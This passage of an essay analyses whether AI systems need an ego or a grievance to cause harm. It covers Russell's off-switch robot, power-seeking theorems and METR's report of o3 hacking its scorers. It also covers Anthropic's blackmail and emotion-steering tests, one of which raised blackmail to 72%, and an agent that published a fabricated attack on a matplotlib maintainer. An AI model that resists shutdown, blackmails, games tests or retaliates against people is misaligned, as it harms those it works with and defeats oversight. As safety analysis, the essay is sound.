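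Feeling might still matter if a machine needs something like human consciousness to plan as well as people do, which MIRI concedes nobody can rule out. In that case, only a conscious machine could be very dangerous. But the danger would come from its skill at planning, and engineers trying to build a better planner might produce consciousness without meaning to.

### Russell's coffee robot

Stuart Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee shows how a machine without feelings could come to resist people. In the Facebook thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he framed it as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which a machine's actions at each step affect the odds of what comes next, and some outcomes carry a reward. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A person might switch it off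 on the way, and it has a button that disables the person. Russell said the robot's best policy is to press the button.

He gave no figures, but simple ones make the reasoning easier to check. In a milder version, the robot can disable its off switch instead of the person. Let the coffee be worth 1, let the chance of being switched off before delivery be 0.1, and let disabling the switch cost the robot a penalty, *c*. A robot that is off earns nothing. Its two options are then worth:

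- leaving the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- disabling the switch: 1 − *c*

A robot that picks the larger number disables the switch whenever 1 − *c* is more than 0.9, that is, whenever the penalty *c* is below 0.1. Russell's original version has no penalty, so the robot disables the switch however small the risk of being switched off.

Now suppose the coffee is worth 100. Leaving the switch alone yields 90 and disabling it yields 100 − *c*, so the penalty has to exceed 10. In general, it has to exceed the chance of being switched off multiplied by the value of the task. A penalty of 1 would therefore look safe in tests with low-value coffee but fail as soon as somebody gave the robot an important job.

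The numbers include no fear of death. Staying on is only an instrumental goal, because the robot can't deliver coffee when it is off. The example therefore answers, in principle, the question raised by the deleted laboratory data. A machine without a will, an ego or a grudge might look for another way in when someone tries to stop it, if the task is valuable enough and the penalty is small enough.

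But the example also assumes that the robot chooses whatever has the highest expected value, and that it knows it has an off switch, that someone may use the switch and that the switch can be disabled. An ordinary coffee machine has none of this knowledge, so it doesn't resist being unplugged. Russell also overstated his case in an interview that LeCun quoted in the thread, where he said that a robot with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself. A robot whose goal is to be off by noon has no reason to stop someone from switching it off at eleven.

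A less obvious assumption is that the robot learns nothing from seeing a person reach for the switch. Suppose instead that the robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It believes that the person will reach for the switch in one case out of ten, and only when going on would do harm worth −5, perhaps because a toddler is in the way. Leaving the switch alone still yields 0.9, while disabling it yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, so the robot leaves the switch alone even without a penalty. Russell favours roughly this remedy. In the thread he argued that developers should stop giving machines a fixed objective and should build them to be uncertain about what people value. The remedy works only as long as the robot has that goal and believes the person knows something it doesn't.

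In a passage MIRI quotes, Russell explains more generally why a harmless goal can have harmful side effects. An objective usually covers only some of the things a machine can affect. The machine will often push one of the others to an extreme if this helps it meet the objective even slightly better, because the objective doesn't penalize doing so. For example, a robot scored only on how fast it delivers coffee would lower its score by slowing down to avoid a cat.

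### LeCun's and Zador's objections

LeCun's first reply was that once the robot has brought the coffee, "its self-preservation instinct disappears" and you can turn it off. He is right, because after delivery the robot has nothing left to gain, so the smallest penalty for disabling the switch is enough to deter it. But this doesn't help anyone who tries to turn it off before delivery, and many useful jobs don't end with one delivery. Suppose the robot has a standing order for 100 cups worth 1 each, with a 0.1 chance before every cup that someone switches it off for good. It can expect to deliver about nine cups if it leaves the switch alone, but all 100 if it disables it. The penalty now has to exceed 91, whereas for a single delivery worth 100, a little over 10 would be enough.

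His remark that instrumental goals are weaker than built-in ones is also partly true here. The robot will give up at most a tenth of the coffee's value to protect itself from a one-in-ten risk. But its drive to protect itself gets stronger as the threat gets more likely, so it is strongest when someone is walking towards the switch.

LeCun's main reply was that only a fool would build such a machine without "safeguard terms in the objective". The penalty *c* is a safeguard term, so he and Russell agreed on the mathematics but not on how reliably people would get the terms right. LeCun offered Facebook as evidence that they would, since the company had stopped maximising clicks years earlier and later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell answered that this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun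 found the episode unremarkable and said machines would be easier to correct than societies, because people can modify a machine's objectives directly.

Both had a point about Facebook, which chose a bad objective and later changed it. The company could do so because its ranking software could neither anticipate nor prevent the change. For a machine like the coffee robot, having its objective changed is much like being switched off, because either could stop it from delivering the coffee. LeCun's confidence in later corrections is therefore justified for software like Facebook's, but the disagreement was about machines that take the possibility of being corrected into account.

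Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author, questioned whether attacking people would ever be the best plan. He pointed out that people retaliate and could build robots whose only job was to protect them from other robots. He added that a robot powerful enough not to worry about this would have endless alternatives, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and gives the correct but hardly natural answer of 642 and −638.

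To add the risk of retaliation to the example, suppose that a successful attack has no drawback for the robot and a failed one gets it switched off. Attacking is then the better choice only if the chance of success is above 90%, because the robot already has a 90% chance of delivering the coffee if it leaves the switch alone. So a weak robot stays peaceful, as Zador expected. But if the chance of being switched off even without attacking rises to 50%, the robot attacks whenever its chance of success is above 50%. The balance of forces restrains the robot, and that balance can change as machines become more capable.

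Zador was probably right that violence would rarely be the best option. But his force field would stop anyone from switching the machine off, and Russell replied that this was one of the things he was trying to prevent. A machine can endanger people without attacking them if it stops them from correcting it while it does something harmful.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell shares Pinker's view that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant. According to the summary in *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she argued that a machine that burned up the universe's energy for a simple task would lack common sense, so calling its intelligence superhuman would be a mistake. The answer to Pinker also applies to her argument, since the coffee robot may know that its owner wants the off switch left alone and still disable it.

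### From one robot to most goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the general argument a decade before the Facebook thread. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". A later article on his site, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), explains that a chess-playing machine would want money to buy chess books and lessons, and would spread copies of itself so that losing one would matter less. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says that his nine-year-old nephew follows the reasoning easily, but that adults have stood up at his lectures, red in the face, to shout that it is wrong.

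A critic at Utrecht University took Omohundro to mean that for goal-seeking systems the end will always justify the means (Responsible Intelligent Systems, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, 2018). That fairly describes the coffee robot without a penalty, but not a robot with a large penalty. Omohundro allows for robots of the second kind with his phrase about special precautions.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned the argument into two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Pinker accepts something very similar when he says that intelligence does not supply goals. The second, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those are useful for achieving many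 different ends. In his book, Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would have reason to acquire unlimited computing hardware and to remove anyone who might interfere.

More money, more computers and fewer interruptions could help a machine achieve almost any goal, but people want the same money and computers for their own purposes. Pinker is right that a randomly chosen goal is unlikely to be world domination, but his argument covers only the independence of intelligence and goals (orthogonality), not this competition for resources.

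In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues set out to prove the claim in the title, where power means the ability to achieve a range of different goals. For example, a machine might have a choice between letting itself be shut down, which leads to a single end state, and staying on, which keeps three other end states within reach. If the four end states are given random values, shutdown is best in only a quarter of cases, so staying on is better for three quarters of possible goals. With 99 other end states instead of three, staying on is better for 99% of possible goals. The paper's theorem extends this kind of counting to a large class of Markov decision processes.

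The result depends on several conditions. The machine's world has a finite number of situations, and the machine always has full information about which one it is in. It always chooses the best action for its goal. Staying on must give it a match for every option it would have after shutting down, and usually more. The strongest version also requires the machine to give the distant future nearly as much weight as the present. "Most goals" means most of the ways of shuffling values among the possible outcomes, which is a count of conceivable goals and doesn't show which goals engineers will choose or training will produce.

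The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked what agents with randomly selected desires would tend to choose, and found biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping their present desires, and having more choices open later. He did not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and he concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. David Thorstad argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems do not establish that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity.

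These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that one can prove by reasoning alone that AI will seize power. An agent can keep its own options open without taking away other people's, as a cautious investor does every day. But developers give real machines jobs, not random goals, and a machine must be running to do nearly any job. The case for expecting a coffee robot to keep people from using its off switch therefore doesn't depend on a theorem about random goals. However, developers also add rules and penalties to the jobs, and those can outweigh the instrumental goal of staying on, just as *c* does.

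### One goal or many

Even people who worry about AI have doubts about how well the coffee robot represents real systems. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described in *The Adolescence of Technology* how the usual argument applies to a trained model. Developers train the model on many kinds of tasks, such as writing apps and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with all of them, the argument goes, so the model learns a general habit of seeking power and carries it into the real world.

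Amodei thinks the argument mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. It assumes that a model is fixated on one narrow, coherent goal and works out everything else from it. His researchers have found that models are much messier and absorb a wide range of humanlike motivations from text. Training can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve, so it need not derive its methods from the goal alone. He adds that people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often tidy stories about them turn out wrong. Amodei heads a company that sells such systems, so he has an interest in believing that disaster isn't the default, though in the same essay he calls the danger real and supports laws against it.

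Turner now says on his website, TurnTrout, that his own field is mistaken to treat a reward as the goal of the system that receives it. He writes that reward "chisels circuits into the AI", meaning that it changes the network's connections and so its habits. A model rewarded for fetching coffee might end up pursuing coffee, or approval, or nothing beyond a set of useful routines. LeCun made a similar point in the thread when he said that the systems of 2019 were trained in advance to optimise an objective and then worked without regard to it, so they could not depart from what they had learned. Turner thought that everyone in the thread was arguing about the wrong question, and should have asked how likely it was that seeking power would be the best policy for the goals a machine might have, or that a machine would learn to seek it.

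The calculation above assumes a machine that weighs its options consistently. One with a jumble of motives might leave the switch alone out of habit, or because its training taught it to defer to people. But Amodei points out that models have to become more coherent over time to finish longer tasks, so his objection may lose some of its force as they improve. He still holds a milder version of the worry, which is that models develop many kinds of unwanted behaviour for many reasons. He expects some of it to be focused and persistent, and some of that to be destructive. He thinks the risk is worth taking seriously even without a particular story about how it arises, but he rejects the claim that first principles show it to be inevitable or even probable.

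His version allows for a drive for power but doesn't require one. He thinks a model could become power-hungry simply by imitating a power-hungry character from fiction. Such a model would have acquired something like an ego.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is a kind of misbehaviour common enough to measure. A model does it when it scores well on a task without doing what the score was meant to capture. This can happen simply because training strengthens whatever scored well, whether that was a good solution or a trick that fooled the scorer. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests may solve the problem or may find a way to pass the tests without solving it, and both earn the same reward.

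Researchers expected this long before they saw it in language models. In his reply to Searle, Hibbard warned of machines that deceive themselves about what they observe or tamper with the source of their approval, which he noted might be a human being. Russell also warned, in the Facebook thread, that a system that learns from rewards while dealing with people can raise its score by learning to manipulate them.

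METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, gave difficult research-engineering tasks with automatic scoring to o3, a model that OpenAI released in spring 2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the model hacked the scoring in about 30% of its runs. One task was to make a piece of code run faster. The model instead searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring program had already worked out, and returned that. It also disabled the mechanism that the scorer needed to time it properly. On a larger set of more ordinary tasks, the rate was below 1%. METR suggested that the rate might have been higher on the research tasks because the model could see the scoring code.

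METR also asked the model whether its actions had matched the user's intentions, and it answered no ten times out of ten. This bears on Pinker and Mitchell's objection that a clever machine would understand what people meant, because the model had cheated even though it could tell what the user meant, at least when asked.

No one had wronged o3, and nothing suggests that it was protecting itself or had anything against METR. Habits that had once earned high scores would be enough to explain the behaviour. The harm was slight, since METR lost only a valid test result, but the same behaviour could hurt someone if it produced hospital software that only appeared to work. The result supports the view that a machine can knowingly do something other than what its users want, in the thin sense of "knowingly" that Shah and colleagues use. It doesn't show that a machine will resist being switched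 off, and o3 is now an old model.

Amodei describes a Claude model that Anthropic told not to cheat but trained in environments where cheating, or reward hacking, was possible. After the model cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei says Anthropic solved the problem by instructing the model instead to hack whenever it could, because this would help the company understand its training environments. He thinks the model had behaved destructively because it had come to regard itself as a bad person. If he is right, reward hacking starts without anything like an ego but can produce something that resembles one.

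### Which motives harm requires

Grievance is the easiest of the three motives to rule out as a requirement, because a machine that feels no injustice may still have other reasons to do what a vengeful one would do. The coffee robot, for example, disables the switch without resenting the person who reaches for it. An essay on the website Edge applies the argument from evolution to the desire for revenge and concludes that it will never occur to computers to turn evil, but this doesn't rule out harm done for other reasons.

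Harm doesn't require an ego either. Before it delivers the coffee, a robot that protects itself only to finish the job may behave exactly like one that values its own survival, so the lack of an ego doesn't make it any safer for someone who gets in its way. After delivery, the coffee robot lets anyone switch it off, but a machine with an ego does not. An ego is therefore worth looking for in real systems, because it would remove the one natural limit that LeCun identified.

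Volition is a harder question because the answer depends on which aims count as the machine's own. Some harm needs no volition on any definition. MIRI gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm whose defective software made millions of unintended trades in 45 minutes in 2012 and lost the firm $440 million. A defender of the motive claim can dismiss this as a malfunction, since the software wasn't working against anyone. The coffee robot is harder to dismiss. Its owner chose its final aim, but nobody told it to protect the switch. If aims that a machine derives for itself count as its own, the robot has a minimal will and isn't a counterexample to the motive claim. But then the claim isn't reassuring, because any machine that can plan a difficult task must be able to derive such aims. If they don't count, the robot has no will and can still be dangerous, so the claim is false.

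Samuel would have chosen the second option. He called such aims "subsidiary intentions" and attributed them to the programmer. That is a reasonable account of where they come from, but it would not help the programmer switch the robot off.

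## Do today's AI systems act as if they had an ego or a grievance?

The coffee robot would stop people from switching it off even though it neither valued its own survival nor resented anyone. Language models, by contrast, learned from human writing, which is full of people who fear for their lives and hold grudges, and some models now behave as though they did too. Researchers have documented this behaviour well but know less about its causes, which matters because different causes call for different remedies.

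### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether language models would act against the company they worked for. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reuses the test and describes the set-up. The model handles email for a fictional company under the name Alex. The emails show that the company is about to replace the model with another AI system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an extramarital affair. The model can carry on with its work or threaten to expose him.

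Anthropic's report, *Agentic Misalignment*, covered 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do this kind of harm, and that it knew of no such case in real use. Some models also act in other ways to avoid being shut down or replaced in laboratory tests.

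These rates don't predict how often an AI office assistant will blackmail someone, because Anthropic had built a situation in which blackmail was tempting. They are also for models from mid-2025. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios, and Anthropic says the released version rarely does so. The scenarios were not identical, so the 96% and 22% rates are only roughly comparable.

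When the model harms someone to avoid being replaced, staying in place could be merely an instrumental goal, even though the behaviour looks at first like the work of an ego. Alex has a job to do and can't do it if the company replaces it. Anthropic concluded in 2025 that the harmful behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not from confusion or error. Its evidence was largely the reasoning that models write out before they act, and Anthropic's next study gave reasons to doubt how much that text reveals.

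### Desperation, calm and anger

A functional emotion is an internal state that affects a model's behaviour as an emotion affects a person's, whether or not the model feels anything. In the 2026 study, Anthropic's researchers looked for such states inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, such as "afraid" and "proud". They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded the activity of its artificial neurons. The pattern typical of the stories about fear became the "afraid" vector, a list of numbers showing how strongly each neuron contributes to that pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that the model wrote 1,000 stories per emotion.

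To test whether these vectors were only picking up frightened vocabulary, the researchers wrote messages that differed only in a number. In one, a user reports having taken a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. As the dose rose from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model answered, and the "calm" vector became less active.

In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector rose while the model read other people's desperate emails, such as the executive's plea to a colleague to keep quiet. It rose again while the model wrote its own response. It peaked as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine email.

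To test whether the vectors influenced the model's decisions or merely accompanied them, the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened them while the model worked, a technique called steering. Strengthening "desperate" raised the blackmail rate above 22%, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) cite the full paper as showing that steering towards desperation raised the rate to 72% and steering the other way lowered it to 0%.

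A moderate amount of anger made blackmail more common, but with a large amount the model told the entire company about the affair, which left it with no leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also made blackmail more common, as if the model had lost a reason to hesitate.

The researchers saw something similar in reward hacking. They gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as adding a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. After failing at this task, the model wrote a shortcut that relied on a mathematical property shared by all the test lists. The shortcut passed the tests but would not work on lists without that property. The "desperate" vector rose with each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and fell when the tests passed. Across a set of such tasks, strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, and strengthening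 the "calm" vector made it cheat less.

When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated and its writing included outbursts in capital letters. When they strengthened "desperate", cheating increased just as much, but the written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. So something like desperation could have been driving the models in the 2025 tests, even though their reasoning sounded strategic.

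Anthropic says that none of this shows whether a language model feels anything. The study is also weaker evidence of an ego than the blackmail suggests. The "desperate" vector becomes active when the model faces replacement, but also when it is failing a programming test or using up its allowance of text in a long session. The vector seems to represent pressure in general rather than a fear of ceasing to exist.

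The study doesn't show a grievance either. In one example, a user asked for help getting low-income young people to spend more time in an app, singling out those with "high-spending behavior". The "angry" vector was active throughout the model's reasoning about the request. In a person, this would be indignation on behalf of others rather than a personal grievance.

Goldenberg and Gross object to calling these states emotions, even functional ones. They argue that human emotion involves both interpreting a situation and reorganising how the mind deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions, prepares the body to act, and lasts long enough to shape a whole episode of behaviour. They grant that Claude does something like interpreting but find no sign of reorganising. They add that the same emotion produces varying patterns of activity in human brains, so a consistent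 "fear" vector looks to them more like knowledge of what fear is than fear itself. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise says that the best current evidence concerns concepts of emotions, not complete artificial emotions.

This is a good argument about the word "emotion", but it doesn't remove the safety problem. If strengthening a concept more than triples the rate of blackmail, developers have reason to monitor that concept whatever they call it. The objection is stronger against the idea that models bear grudges, because a grudge has to last. Anthropic found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text. While the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions. The study doesn't show a model carrying anger from one task to the next. An agent that keeps notes might not need to, since it could write down a slight and read about it later.

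### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered a change to matplotlib, free charting software for the programming language Python. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, rejected it. The project requires that a person who understands the code be involved in every contribution, and the maintainers had reserved this task for human beginners. The agent responded by publishing a blog post about Shambaugh and linking to it in the discussion.

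In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh reports that the agent searched his past contributions for hypocrisy and the web for personal information. It then published a post that accused him of prejudice and claimed that he was insecure, feared that AI would make him worthless and was protecting "his little fiefdom". It made up some of the details. Mossdorf adds in *WTF*, a report for the German technology site heise, that the agent complained of unequal treatment because its own change made the code 36% faster, while one of Shambaugh's had made it only 25% faster. In another post, the agent concluded that one should fight back against discrimination. About a day after the attack, it published an apology, admitting that it had "crossed a line".

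Outwardly, the attack meets the definition of a grievance, since the agent claimed to have been wronged and tried to retaliate. It also persuaded people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

But a person may have been behind the attack. The programmer Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the agent could well have done this by itself, but that its owner could just as easily have told it to. Shambaugh found from the activity log that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. No one person could have typed all of that, though in a later interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he allowed that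 someone might have steered the agent part of the time.

The operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement reproduced by Shambaugh, the operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, and claimed to have supervised it with messages of five to ten words, typically telling it to answer comments without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out, and recalled that their only response to the criticism that followed was to tell the agent to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* notes that the operator apologised but did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

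Nobody can check this account, because its author is anonymous and has published no record of the messages. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a person wrote everything or prompted a chatbot to write it. These are the victim's own guesses, but he was careful and set out the evidence for each possibility.

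The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, keeps each agent's character in a plain-English file called SOUL.md, which both the owner and the agent can edit. The standard version already describes the agent as "becoming someone". Rathbun's version described it as important and a "scientific programming God", with instructions to have strong opinions, never stand down when it was right, and not let humans or AI bully it. The file also included an instruction not to be an asshole, which the agent evidently did not follow.

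The file contains no instruction to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. But an agent told to think of itself as important and to resist bullies has been given something like an ego, and it may treat an ordinary rejection as an insult. The operator claimed not to know when the line about not standing down was added, so the agent may have added it itself.

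### Character, calculation or test?

Some people dismissed the hype around OpenClaw by saying that its agents are merely computers playing characters. Shambaugh replied that when a man breaks into your house, it doesn't matter whether he is a career criminal or just trying out the lifestyle. That is true for the victim, but anyone trying to prevent the next attack needs to know whether the character caused this one, because a character in a text file is easy to change.

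A persona is a humanlike character that a language model has learned from text and can act out. Amodei thinks later training does more to select among these personas than to give the model a new goal. Anthropic's researchers compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. On this view, a model threatened with replacement may resort to blackmail because a cornered character in a novel might, or because it has learned from science fiction that AIs behave this way. Likewise, an agent may respond to rejection with an indignant post because programmers do.

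Amodei describes a laboratory experiment that fits this view well. Researchers gave Claude training material suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and the model then deceived the company's employees and undermined their instructions. He attributes this to the model's belief that it should work against evil people. It behaved more like a conscientious employee who finds out that he works for criminals than like someone who craves power or survival.

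The rival explanation is that the model works out what its goal requires, as the coffee robot does. Blackmail might keep Alex in its job, and shaming Shambaugh might get the code accepted. Neither step requires a character. But the steering results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Making the model calmer stopped the blackmail, even though its instructions, the affair and the approaching replacement were unchanged. The angriest version of the model exposed the affair to everyone, which was unlikely to save its job but is something a furious person might do. These results don't refute the explanation, because steering might have disrupted the model's calculations as well as its mood. And turning anger up doesn't show that anger caused any blackmail in the unaltered model.

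A persona and ordinary planning can also work together. An AI may want to stay in its job because of its persona, and then plan how to do so. The matplotlib attack could have come about in the same way, if the file made the AI proud and the AI then used web searches to further its plan.

The tests themselves may also produce the behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some of the ape researchers reported remarkable conversations with their animals. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that much of the signing copied what the teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues argued that researchers studying AI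 scheming, like the ape researchers, were too ready to see human traits, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing.

The criticism applies unevenly to the evidence here. The matplotlib case is an anecdote, though an unusually well-documented one. The 2025 blackmail tests counted results over many runs, but their scenario combined an affair, a looming replacement and a deadline, much like the opening of a thriller, and a program trained to continue text may just be continuing the story. The emotion study is less anecdotal because the researchers changed one thing inside the model and measured the effect on the blackmail rate, but it used the same scenario.

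Amodei defends such tests against the charge of entrapment by arguing that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that their effects may look obvious only in retrospect. He cites the Claude model that came to regard itself as bad after cheating, because this happened in training environments Anthropic really used. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that artificial tests prove nothing. But it doesn't show how common such traps are, so we can't use the blackmail rate in a test to estimate how likely blackmail is in the real world.

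There is also evidence that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. In Anthropic's 2025 report, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, since whatever made the model suspicious might also have made it cautious. Amodei reports a more direct experiment, in which researchers altered a model's internal state to make it believe it was not being evaluated, and its behaviour got worse. If models misbehaved only to suit what they took to be a story or a test, one would expect its behaviour to improve. The finding also makes the good behaviour of newer models harder to interpret. The released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone, but Amodei says that the model recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests.

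### How to tell the explanations apart

Someone could repeat the blackmail test but add an email saying that the new system will do Alex's work just as well. This would remove the reason for blackmail if the model were reasoning only from the goal of getting the work done, but not if it were playing a character that is afraid of being replaced. If the blackmail rate stayed high, that would suggest the model was playing such a character, and so acting as if it had an ego.

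Developers could also train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes stories about rebellious machines, and compare how they treat the executive. The model trained without those stories should blackmail him less often if the behavior is an imitation of fictional AI, but about as often if it comes from reasoning about what its goal requires. The experiment would be expensive and hard to do cleanly, because human writing contains plenty of blackmail that has nothing to do with robots. Anthropic suggests that developers choose training text with more examples of people staying calm under pressure, so a version of the experiment may happen as a by-product.

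The matplotlib case would be easier to investigate. Researchers could give an agent Rathbun's file, reject its code in a closed copy of the project and count how often it attacks the maintainer. They could repeat the test with the standard file, and then with Rathbun's file after removing the lines about godhood and standing down one at a time. But they would need the operator's messages and the file's editing history to find out what happened in February. Shambaugh asked for that history before the operator came forward, and the operator's statement doesn't include it.

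Until someone does this work, imitation is the best single explanation, because it accounts for the anger results, the tone of the attack on Shambaugh and the blackmail. *Functional Emotion Without Character* mentions that the patterns representing the emotions of whoever is speaking overlap with those that researchers extracted from stories about other people. The model therefore seems to represent its own character's desperation in much the same way as a fictional character's, which supports the imitation explanation. But the case for imitation relies heavily on one company's research on its own models.

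### If a machine could be wronged

An AI system can act as if it had a grievance without having been wronged. To be wronged, it would need interests that others could harm, and many philosophers think it would also need to be able to feel. No experiment described so far settles whether any AI system meets either condition.

Even a machine that met them could be wrong about how it had been treated. Rathbun's complaint was a poor one. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the task for beginners than it would have taken him to do it himself, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having, so Shambaugh says they would not have accepted the code from anyone. Conversely, a machine that people really were mistreating might have been trained to stay cheerful and helpful, in which case its treatment would be a moral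 problem but would not make it dangerous.

In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", advised against giving robots humanlike emotions. He thought that if robots looked sad or angry, people, starting with children, would treat them as persons. Robots would then gain a position in human society, which he considered complicated enough already. He believed engineers could easily follow his advice, because making a robot emotional would take extra work beyond making it intelligent.

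For language models, following McCarthy's advice may require the special effort that he thought it would save. Anthropic's researchers found that the emotion vectors come from the first stage of training, on human writing. Nobody deliberately added them. Later training changed when they became active, making Sonnet 4.5 more "broody" and "gloomy" and less "enthusiastic", but did not remove them. If developers tried to follow the advice by simply training a model not to express emotions, Anthropic warns, they might leave the internal patterns in place and teach the model to hide them, which would make it harder to monitor.

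The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein take the opposite approach. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they propose giving some AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that people and a powerful AI with different goals may each have reason to attack first, and that rights would give both sides something to lose. This argument doesn't depend on whether the systems feel anything.

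To illustrate the reasoning with invented figures, suppose living in peace without trade is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 4 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and if both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Now suppose enforceable contracts let the two sides trade, which adds 2 for each as long as both keep the peace. Peace is now worth 5, and attacking a peaceful partner is still worth only 4. But attacking remains the best response to an attack, so each side still needs some confidence that the other won't attack.

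The gain from trade also has to exceed 1 in this example, or attacking becomes the better choice again. This is the proposal's weak point, because a machine that can do nearly everything better than people may have little reason to buy anything from them. The right to own property would also let it accumulate resources. Rights can remove a reason to attack only if the system weighs gains and losses consistently. They would do little to stop a system that attacks people because it is playing an angry character.

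In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims start from the idea that AI systems could have welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for them. They point out that many of the safety measures developers use, such as confining AI systems, watching them constantly, deceiving them in tests, altering their values and shutting them down, would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans or animals. They conclude that the tension between safety and welfare is moderately strong, and they recommend looking first for measures that serve both.

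In studies of blackmail, researchers falsely told a model that it was about to be replaced. In the later study, they also strengthened its "desperate" vector to see what it would do. These experiments harmed nobody unless something in the model can feel, in which case they caused distress in order to learn how to prevent blackmail. Anthropic proposes, among other remedies, teaching models not to associate failing software tests with desperation. This would be welcome either way, because a calmer model cheats less and, if it has any welfare, is presumably better off.

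Switching a system off allows no such compromise. A model that could be wronged might have a real complaint about being shut down, but people might still need to do it, for example because the model was threatening someone. Similarly, a court can restrain a violent man whose grievance is genuine. His grievance affects what the court owes him and what others should have done earlier, but it doesn't oblige anyone to let the violence continue.

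## How much of the harm so far comes from human carelessness?

We can explain most of the damage computers have done without a grievance, real or acted. Software has killed patients and ruined companies because people wrote it badly, tested it too little or ignored its warnings. Many people expect AI to be dangerous in the same way.

Love thought AI more likely to go wrong through incompetence than through malice, like an autopilot that malfunctions and crashes a jumbo jet. He added that human pilots have killed their passengers on purpose, and that if machines ever come for us, other people will probably have sent them. O'Reilly argued that the problem is "human volition", not the computer's. Face-recognition software does nothing interesting until someone connects it to a system that acts, such as an armed drone, and people are bad at judging the risks of doing so. Even if a robot decided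 to destroy humanity, some human would almost certainly have enabled the decision.

Leaving malice aside, the best version of the carelessness claim is that in nearly every serious accident so far, a competent person with the knowledge available at the time would have acted differently and prevented the harm. An accident could count against this claim if people took reasonable care and still failed to prevent it, or if their lapse mattered less than something in the system itself.

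### Two disasters in which the software had no aim

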